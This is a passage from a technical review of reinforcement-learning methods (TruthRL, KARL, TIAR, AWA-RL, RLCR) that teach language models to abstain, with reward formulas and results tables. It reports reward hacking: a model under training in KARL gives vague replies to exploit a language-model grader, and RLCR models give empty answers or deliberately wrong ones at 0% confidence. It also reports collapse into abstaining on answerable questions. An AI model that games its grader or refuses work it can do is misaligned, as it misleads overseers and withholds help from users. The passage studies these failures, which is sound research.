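| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

TruthRL more than halved the prompted model's error rate and raised its accuracy. Compared with the binary run, it gave 3.7 points fewer correct answers but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. That is a better result if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the reward for a correct one.

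Accuracy didn't always rise. The next table averages the four benchmarks and gives correct and wrong answers in percent.

| | Prompting only | Binary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama, no retrieval | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama, with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

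In three of the four settings, the model answered fewer questions correctly after TruthRL training than before. Qwen without retrieval lost the most, about 4 points, and its accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Both models scored below zero on MuSiQue with and without retrieval, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

The headline measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, is also the average of the ternary reward, so it isn't surprising that the method trained on that reward usually did best. The larger models had less to gain. On CRAG with retrieval, TruthRL raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 1.9 to 27.4 and the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.1 to 40.0.

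The grader mattered as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a rule-based checker, the trained model got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and essentially none right, so it abstained on about 96%. A strict checker probably marks many correct answers wrong, so answering earns less reward than it should. Che and colleagues argue that a ternary reward can cause such a collapse into abstention even without grading errors.

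### Extra credit for questions beyond the model's knowledge

Wei and colleagues tried rewarding abstention more strongly on questions the model can't answer at all. They marked a question as beyond the model's knowledge if none of the 256 attempts that R-Tuning relies on was correct. On those questions, "I don't know" earned +1 and any other response earned −1.

The extra credit raised Llama's average score with retrieval from 4.5 to 11.7 when added to the binary reward, but lowered it from 25.6 to 23.2 when added to the ternary reward. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed labels, which go out of date as the model learns.

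A more specific reason may lie in how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards, so an abstention worth +1 gets the same advantage as one worth 0. *KARL* (2026) points out that any abstention reward above the score for a wrong answer favours abstaining in such groups. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to +1 therefore changes nothing until the model finds a correct answer to a question marked as beyond its knowledge, and the rule then scores that correct answer −1.

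### Higher and lower rewards for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which correspond to break-even confidences of 25% and 75%. On CRAG with retrieval, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions when trained at −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. They concluded that 0 is best, but they also scored abstentions as 0 in the test. If abstentions count as +0.5 in the test, the model trained at +0.5 scores about 51.6 and the one trained at 0 scores about 49.2.

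*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sweep on two small models, using medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
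| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The results follow the break-even formula closely. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with an abstention reward of −0.5, abstaining never beats guessing, and neither model abstained. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% when the break-even passed 47%, its accuracy before training. Qwen started at 67.5% accuracy, above every break-even in the table, and never abstained on every question. But the test set had only around 100 questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

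On open-ended mathematics, the same method did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" on 0.03% of problems, so with eight outputs per prompt, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention to reinforce. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate "I don't know" on 30% of questions. They chose those questions at random, so this step could not teach the model which questions it could answer. After reinforcement learning, that version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. The run that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong, which is far better unless errors are very harmful. Jha and colleagues present the 26% as a large cut in errors, but they are comparing it with the untrained model.

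The abstention reward controls coverage less reliably in other settings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions, without retrieval. In a sweep of the abstention reward on one model, coverage was nearly complete at −1, the same reward as for an error. It dropped abruptly at −0.9, and raising the reward further made little difference. In eight of the nine model-dataset pairs, coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points across rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5.

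GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which could explain the sudden drop. In a group with no correct answers, this makes a reward of −0.9 for "I don't know" equivalent to a reward of 0. The exact value matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer, and those are more common when the model has four options to choose from or documents to read.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. Its Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward) compares a response with web pages and gives it 0 if a verifier model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns 1. The break-even confidence is therefore 100%, and a model that only maximised this reward could abstain on everything.

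A penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour, known as a KL penalty, keeps the model answering. In the ideal trade-off between reward and penalty, correct answers and abstentions gain probability by the same factor, while wrong answers lose probability. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 36% of the time and abstains 4% of the time. Removing the wrong answers leaves 94% correct answers and 6% abstentions. If the model instead starts with 2% correct answers, 94% wrong answers and 4% abstentions, the same process leaves 33% correct answers and 67% abstentions. The model's original behaviour therefore determines where it abstains. If the penalty is too weak, the model earns its reward with short, uninformative replies, as Chen and colleagues found.

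After training on real user requests, Qwen3-8B answered 26.8% of the short factual questions in PopQA wrongly, down from 71.2%, and abstained on 55.2%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. In written biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

### Did the models learn their own limits?

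A model could make fewer errors by learning which questions it gets wrong and saying "I don't know" to those, or by saying it more often on every question. The second is a risk because training on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this in code models they rewarded for finding bugs. When the reward for a confirmed bug was too high, the models labelled about half of correct programs as buggy.

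In TruthRL's comparison, R-Tuning seems to have given the model a habit of abstaining. The prompted Llama model correctly answered 83.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3% of them. TruthRL abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right, so its training on factual questions had not made it decline everything.

A higher correct-minus-wrong score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned when to abstain. Without retrieval, Qwen's average rose from −38.7 to 5.7 under TruthRL, but always abstaining scores 0, so indiscriminate abstention could explain most of that gain. Llama's result on CRAG with retrieval is better evidence because its score started above zero, so abstaining at random would have lowered it.

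On CRAG without retrieval, Qwen trained with TruthRL answered 34% of the questions and got 74% of those right. The model trained with a binary reward answered almost everything. If the two models' answers were otherwise similar, about 16% of the binary-reward model's answers to the questions TruthRL declined were correct, so TruthRL mostly withheld wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether the trained model was withholding answers it knew, by making it guess. It then got 20.6% of PopQA questions right, against 20.2% for the original model, so it hadn't lost knowledge. When allowed to abstain, it declined 55% of the questions and got about 18% of all questions right. Guessing therefore added less than 3 percentage points, which means the model could correctly answer only about one in twenty of the questions it had declined. If it had a general habit of declining, it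 would probably have turned down more questions it could answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models need reinforcement learning to choose which questions to decline. They added an outside filter to the models from before TruthRL training. For each question, the filter sampled ten more answers and withheld the original if the meanings of those ten varied too much. The researchers set the filter to answer as many questions as TruthRL did. The original models would have given wrong answers to 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter declined.

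TruthRL still had a lower error rate on the questions it answered, 26.9% against 31.3%, because training had improved the answers themselves. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on CRAG questions of the form "Which is larger, A or B?", where accuracy rose from 49.5% to 68.9% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with the binary reward and added a filter, a simple classifier that predicted from a model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. At the same coverage as TruthRL, this combination had an error rate of 26.0%, slightly below TruthRL's 26.9%, and its coverage could be changed without retraining. Binary training had removed the incentive to say "I don't know", but the classifier could still identify many of the answers that were likely to be wrong from the models' activations.

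## Training runs that end with the model abstaining on everything

Granite-3.3-2B stopped answering altogether under a reward rule that made abstaining earn more on average than answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, by Che and colleagues, shows that a penalty for wrong answers can also train a model to abstain when answering would earn more. The model can learn to abstain on questions it would get right about 95% of the time, even when the break-even accuracy is only 82%.

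### How the drift starts and why it doesn't stop

The rule gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −4.5 for a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence is 4.5/5.5, or 82%. In one of the researchers' simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering earns these average scores:

- 90% questions: 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = +0.45
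- 20% questions: 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4
- both kinds together: (0.45 − 3.4) / 2 = −1.475

The best policy is to answer questions the model has a 90% chance of getting right and abstain on those where it has a 20% chance. But the model starts out overconfident, answering about 88% of questions and barely distinguishing between the two kinds. The same parameters control its decision on every question, so a training step that discourages answering a 20% question also discourages answering a 90% question. Because the losses are much larger than the gains, training makes the model less likely to answer both kinds.

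This drift ought to reverse once the model has mostly stopped answering the bad questions. It doesn't, because of how the gradient depends on the probability of answering, P. For a single question, the push on the model's log-odds of answering is

P × (1 − P) × [average score from answering − β × (current log-odds − original log-odds)]

The second term in the brackets comes from the KL penalty, whose strength is β. Both terms are multiplied by P × (1 − P), which is 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time and 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets almost no evidence that answering would earn more reward. The KL penalty's pull back towards the original model weakens at the same rate.

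The KL penalty for always abstaining is also small. If the original model answers 88% of the time, always abstaining has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the penalty is 0.002 points per question, while answering 88% of both kinds of question loses about 1.3 points. Che and colleagues point out that the reverse KL divergence, which averages over what the original model would have written, doesn't have this weakness. It grows without limit as the model stops answering, so it would preserve at least a small rate of answering, but the usual training recipe uses the other direction.

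A developer watching the reward curve might think the run is improving, because the average reward climbs from well below zero towards zero as the model abstains more. The share of questions answered shows the collapse immediately.

### Three conditions for collapse

The proof requires three conditions, and in the class of models it covers, removing any one of them prevents the collapse.

**Answering everything loses points on average** because the model in the simulation is right 55% of the time overall and needs 82% to break even. With a penalty of 1, the break-even accuracy falls to 50%, and the same model learns the best policy.

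The simulated model computes its log-odds of answering from a confidence signal limited to a fixed range, using the same four parameters for every question. When each question had its own parameter instead, the model answered 25.9% of questions, exactly the ideal share in that test. Removing the limit on the signal's range also let the model recover.

**The model samples abstaining as an action during training.** The researchers' own fix removes this condition by having the model answer every question and report a confidence, and applying a threshold only after training.

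Even when all three conditions hold, the model eventually starts answering some questions again. It still samples a few answers, and these slowly teach it to favour the questions where answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Recovery can take extremely long. In one simulated case, abstaining was still the model's most likely output on every question after ten million units of training time, a thousand times the length of the main simulation.

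### How group normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Take a group of eight outputs with one answer and seven abstentions. If the answer is wrong, its reward is −λ, where λ is the penalty, and the other seven rewards are 0. The mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

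(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −7/√7 = −√7

The penalty cancels. If the answer is correct, the same calculation gives +√7.

| Penalty | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the wrong answer | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 | −0.88 |
| 4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 | −3.94 |
| 9 | −1.125 | 2.98 | −2.65 | −7.88 |

If the model is right with probability p, its single answer has an average advantage of (2p − 1) × √7, which is positive whenever p is above one half. So once answers are rare, training moves the model towards a break-even of 50%, whatever the penalty. For example, with a penalty of 4.5, answering a question with a 70% chance of success loses 0.65 points on average, yet the answer's average advantage is +1.06. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage still depends on the size of the penalty, and the break-even stays at 82%.

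The distortion applies only when groups rarely contain more than one answer. When answers are more common, normalisation changes the speed of learning but keeps the designed threshold. For questions between 50% and 82%, training therefore lowers the answer rate when it is high and raises it when it is very low. Che and colleagues calculate that this rate settles at a level roughly inversely proportional to the group size, which is the number of outputs sampled per prompt. Developers usually choose that number for reasons other than its effect on how often the model answers.

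Some training systems discard groups in which every output earned the same reward and sample new ones until the batch is full. This doesn't prevent the collapse either. Each update is larger because every group in the batch contributes to it, but the system has to generate more outputs to fill the batch, and the expected drift per output stays the same.

### Experiments on Qwen2.5

In the main experiment, the researchers trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, again with a break-even of 82%. They chose the training mix to meet the first condition. On 80% of the questions, the model's accuracy was only 15 to 35%, and on the other 20% it was at least 90%. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and a refusal ended the output. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering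 instead of estimating it from samples.

The researchers tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them rather than abstaining fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was no higher than 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still answer correctly, since it was right 94 to 97% of the time throughout training when forced to answer. At 95% accuracy, answering would have earned an average of 0.725 points per question.

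A control run kept the same data, random numbers and KL penalty but removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions. The median probability of answering the well-known questions then stayed at 1.000 at every check, in all three pairs of runs. So the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions had caused the model to stop answering the well-known ones. At the end of the penalised runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was 0, compared with a size of 108 in the control, and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 0.000000001.

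Qwen2.5-7B began more cautiously, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to abstain. Its answer probability still fell to about 0.0001 within ten steps and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median on well-known questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still abstaining on many of them. This late recovery matches the theory, though it comes from one run. Most developers also wouldn't train long enough to see it. The TIAR and AWA-RL experiments described below, for example, trained for only 20 and 90 steps.

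### Why other runs kept answering

The experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but under conditions built to produce it. Che and colleagues tested one model family on a deliberately unfavourable mix, with a forced choice at the first token. The proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers, in which the same parameters decide whether to answer and what to say, so the evidence for those models comes from the experiments. The training method in the full-model runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the claim about normalisation rests on exact calculation and on a four-parameter decision rule trained on signals from the 1.5B model.

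TruthRL reduced wrong answers without this kind of collapse in its main runs, and Che and colleagues see no contradiction. TruthRL's penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which already puts the break-even point at 50%, so normalisation doesn't change it. Retrieved documents may also have given answering a positive average reward, which would remove the first condition for collapse. That fits the results on CRAG with retrieval, where the prompted Llama model gave more correct answers than wrong ones even before training.

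Leaderboards can't show how many models meet the first condition, because they don't show how a model would have done on the questions it declined. Che and colleagues use AA-Omniscience scores to make a narrower prediction. If a model answers whenever its confidence passes a sharp threshold, a score below zero implies that training with a penalty of 1 would at first push it towards abstaining. At least 33 models scored below zero at the benchmark's launch. That evidence is dated, since the leading models now score far above zero, but a positive score doesn't rule out an early drift towards abstaining. The initial push depends mainly on the questions the model is about equally likely to answer or decline.

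A model can also avoid abstaining on everything by improving quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with a penalty that put the break-even at 75%. The model started at 70% accuracy on the problems it answered, but it passed 75% within 40 steps and kept answering. Some of that rise could have come from abstaining on the hardest problems, but the model was probably also learning to solve them, because accuracy rose from 71% to 79% in a run with a much lower penalty, where it hardly abstained. With a break-even of 90%, accuracy reached only 80% and 77% in two runs, which was too low for answering to score better than abstaining.

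*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained on logic puzzles and competition mathematics first learned to solve the problems and then learned to abstain selectively. Their error rates varied in an orderly way with the penalty. Reasoning skills can improve a great deal during training, but factual recall without documents usually improves less, so on recall questions a model has fewer ways to avoid penalties other than abstaining.

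### KARL's reward for groups without a correct answer

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University saw the collapse with ordinary text answers and a penalty of only 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions with the ternary reward and no retrieved documents. Before training, the model got 39% right and 55% wrong, so answering lost points on average. With 64 questions per training batch, the model soon abstained on everything, a result they call the "abstention trap". With batches of 128 or 256, its accuracy dropped early in training, but it kept answering some questions. So a model that loses points on average by answering can collapse, but doesn't always.

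Gao and colleagues blame groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common of the groups that affect abstention, and each one reinforces "I don't know". Their remedy, KARL, changes the reward according to whether the group contains a correct answer:

| | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one output is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
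| No output is correct | – | +1 | −1 |

KARL also trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use this reward and half use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, under which groups with no correct answer have no effect. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward. The results for Llama on NaturalQuestions, in percent, show how much the first stage matters:

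| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| KARL without the first stage | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| KARL with only the plain reward in the first stage | 55.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 |

Without the first stage, KARL was little more accurate than the ternary reward. When that stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Training on questions that the model already answered correctly about 90% of the time had a similar effect, and the model then abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

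KARL's reward also favours answering at a lower chance of being correct than the ternary rule does. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, eight attempts include at least one correct answer 83% of the time, so KARL would usually penalise "I don't know" on that question. The ternary rule favours answering only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. This difference helps explain why KARL produced both more correct and more wrong answers than the ternary reward.

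Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty, KARL scores higher than the ternary reward in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. With a three-point penalty, the ternary reward scores slightly above zero for Llama on NaturalQuestions, while KARL scores about −7 per 100 questions.

The researchers also had to stop the model from exploiting the grader. When a language model graded outputs as correct, wrong or abstaining, training produced vague replies that the grader could count as correct if they contained the answer and as abstaining if they didn't. The final system first searches for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" and sends only the remaining replies to the language-model grader, which must mark them correct or wrong.

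### Do TIAR and AWA-RL move the break-even?

Two other methods give a higher reward for abstaining on hard questions than on easy ones. In TIAR, Pan and colleagues start from the ternary reward. They reason that abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so its reward should be (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents AWA-RL, a training method for search agents, which look up documents over several steps before they answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and, before a further adjustment, 1 − p^γ for an abstention. The exponent γ, called the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and lower values reduce the reward for abstaining.

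Substituting each abstention reward into the comparison between answering and abstaining gives the break-even, provided p matches the model's current accuracy:

| Rule | Average reward for answering | Reward for abstaining | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 2p − 1 | 0 | 50% |
| TIAR | 2p − 1 | 1 − 2p | 50% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | p | 1 − p | 50% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | p | 1 − p^0.2 | about 25% |

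Both 1 − 2p and 1 − p keep the break-even at 50% and double the gap in average reward between answering and abstaining on either side of it. At p = 0.3, for example, the ternary rule gives −0.4 on average for answering and 0 for abstaining, while TIAR gives −0.4 and +0.4. The two formulas are the same rule on different scales. Adding 1 to each of TIAR's scores and halving the results gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − p for an abstention.

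The courage factor moves the break-even probability, but by less than Zhang, Fan and colleagues suggest. They compare p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would put the break-even at about 3% when γ is 0.2. But a model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering, not p^γ, so the correct comparison is between p and 1 − p^γ, which puts the break-even at about 25%.

### What TIAR's adjustment achieved

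Pan and colleagues found that putting 1 − 2p directly into the reward, where p is the share of the group's attempts that were correct, also changed the advantages of correct and wrong answers, because it shifted the group's mean and standard deviation. Average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the ternary reward. TIAR therefore calculates the ordinary ternary advantages first and then adds 1 − 2p to those of the abstentions.

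In the prime-counting group with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", p is 1/3, and the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. In a group with three wrong answers and one abstention, it rises from 1.73 to 2.73. TIAR strengthens abstention most in the groups that KARL's first stage tries to neutralise. If every output in a group is an abstention, TIAR makes no adjustment, so it can't correct a model that has already collapsed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues doubt that changing the abstention advantage can fully solve the problem, because the vanishing gradients remain.

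The measured benefit was small. The researchers trained on 656 questions from CRAG for 20 steps and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions in 31 subsets. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it declined. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of the 31 subsets. If a coin toss decided each subset, TIAR would win 17 or more of them over a third of the time.

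Each result also comes from a single training run. Accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with the adjustment at 0.3 of its full size, and 56% at half size. Pan and colleagues think the small adjustment made training unstable. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the uneven pattern, and variation that large would exceed most of the differences between TIAR and the ternary reward.

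### What protects AWA-RL from collapse

Zhang, Fan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fixed rewards for abstaining, using multi-step questions and a Wikipedia search tool. With no reward for abstaining, the model answered 49.3% of questions correctly and abstained on 1.7%. With a reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and answered none correctly.

With an abstention reward of 0.05, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being correct is above 5%, so a competent agent should almost always answer. Normalisation probably explains the result, and it could also explain TruthRL's abrupt loss of coverage at an abstention reward of −0.9. When a group has no correct answer, normalisation gives even a tiny reward the same weight as a large one, and an agent that has not yet learned to search will produce many such groups. Instead of a KL penalty, the runs used a method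 that keeps the model's outputs varied. Che and colleagues prove that a standard bonus for varied outputs fades near total abstention, as the KL penalty does.

The agent didn't collapse if it first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. After this training, a fixed reward of 0.2 led it to abstain on 23.9% of questions, and even a reward of 0.8 led it to abstain on only 44.1%.

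AWA-RL avoided the collapse without the head start. At γ = 0.2 the agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%. A likely reason is the further adjustment, which lowers the abstention reward whenever the agent abstains more often than its measured success rates predict. The formula 1 − p^γ can't be the main reason, because at γ = 0.2 it gives abstention a reward above 0.05 on every question with a success rate below 77%.

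Suppose the expected abstention rate is 30%, the actual rate is 65%, and the formula gives an abstention reward of 0.3. The adjustment subtracts 0.65, leaving −0.35. A wrong answer scores 0, so the agent does better to give any answer than to abstain until the abstention rate falls. This stops the drift toward abstention early, while the agent still samples enough answers to learn from.

The results after the head start allow a comparison with fixed rewards. The figures are percentages, averaged over three sets of questions.

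| Abstention reward | Break-even | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 20% | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | about 25% | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 40% | 46.9 | 19.3 | 33.8 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 50% | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 60% | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 |

At γ = 1, AWA-RL's results fall between those of the fixed rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 in every column, as expected from its break-even of 50%. Varying the reward by question made little difference at this setting. At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL did better than the nearest fixed reward, with 4.1 points more correct answers and only 0.6 points more wrong ones.

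AWA-RL measures each question's success rate once, before this training begins, so the estimate can go out of date. At γ = 1, if the agent initially got a question right 20% of the time, the reward for abstaining on it is 0.8. If the agent improves to 60% on that question, abstaining still has a higher average reward than answering, unless the batch adjustment lowers the reward for abstaining. TIAR and KARL avoid this by estimating the success rate from the current group of outputs, but with only eight outputs their estimates are noisy. When Gao and colleagues cut KARL's groups from eight outputs to four, more solvable questions appeared unsolvable, and accuracy on NaturalQuestions fell from 42.7% to 32.2%.

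## RLCR: scoring a stated confidence instead of an abstention

As a fix, Che and colleagues propose that the model state a confidence with every answer, which moves the decision to abstain out of training. Whoever deploys the model picks a threshold, and the software replaces any answer whose confidence is below it with "I don't know". The same model could then serve a quiz app that shows any answer above 30% and a pharmacy that requires 95%. TruthRL's abstention reward instead fixes the break-even confidence during training.

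Everything then depends on the number the model gives. A right-or-wrong reward ignores that number, so the reward function has to score it too.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. If a model states confidence q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. Suppose the true probability of being right is p. The average penalty is

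p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report affects only (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p, so an honest report gives the lowest average penalty. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance, 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one, the average penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). For a model that is right 70% of the time, this falls as q rises, so the model does best by claiming 100% confidence.

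### The reward

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, comes from MIT. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − Brier penalty

The last column below gives the average for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average at 60% accuracy |
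|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The top and bottom rows together give the ternary reward. Stating 0% confidence scores 0, the same as abstaining, and stating 100% scores +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. RLCR also scores the confidence levels in between.

The average reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² for an honest model (q = p). A model that is right 20% of the time and says so earns 0.04 on average, whereas answering under the ternary rule would score −0.6. An honest model never loses points on average by answering, and it earns more the more often it is right.

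RLCR in effect trains a model for every abstention penalty at once. A rule that gives 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer has a break-even confidence of t, so a model with stated confidence q would answer whenever t is below q. Averaging its score over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 when it is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong, exactly half the RLCR reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward this way, as a replacement for training with randomly drawn thresholds, which was unstable.

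### Gaining by getting worse

The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states its true accuracy p as its confidence averages −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at 40% accuracy, −0.09 at 10% and 0 at 0%. Below 50%, the model scores higher by becoming less accurate and lowering its stated confidence to match. It can always get the maximum score of 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

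Damani and colleagues took a model that had reached 63% accuracy through right-or-wrong training and trained it further on the Brier penalty alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but got nothing right. When they applied the penalty only to the part of the output that discusses and states confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%, because the training no longer affected the answer directly.

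How much weight does correctness need? If a correct answer earns w instead of 1, the honest average becomes p² + (w − 1)p.

| Weight on correctness | 0% accuracy | 10% accuracy | 40% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brier alone) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| 1 (RLCR) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1.44 |

Che and colleagues argue that the weight should be strictly above 1. At exactly 1, the average reward still rises with accuracy, but its slope is zero at 0% accuracy, and going from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01. The top row of the earlier table shows the same problem for a single output. If the model states 0%, a lucky correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, so training doesn't favor it. With a weight of 2, the correct answer would earn 1 more than a wrong one.

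It's hard to say how much this matters in practice. RLCR came within a point of ordinary training's accuracy on the domains it was trained on. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that poorly designed confidence rewards reduce accuracy mostly on harder questions, where a model has the most to gain from giving up. Even among rewards that resist such gaming, the choice of reward affected whether models became overconfident or underconfident.

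Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh it. With a correctness reward of 1, a model that is less than about 65% sure earns more from a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence than from an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues tested this with a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. When trained with the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version didn't resort to deliberately wrong answers and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version, at 59.5% against 62.1%.

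### Training on HotpotQA and mathematics

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation or using a KL penalty. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They trained a second version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

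The next table uses two measures of confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, grouped by stated confidence. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Classifier" means the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards plus a second model of the same size that estimates whether the first model's answers are correct. The last three columns are averages over tests outside the training domain.

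| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | | |
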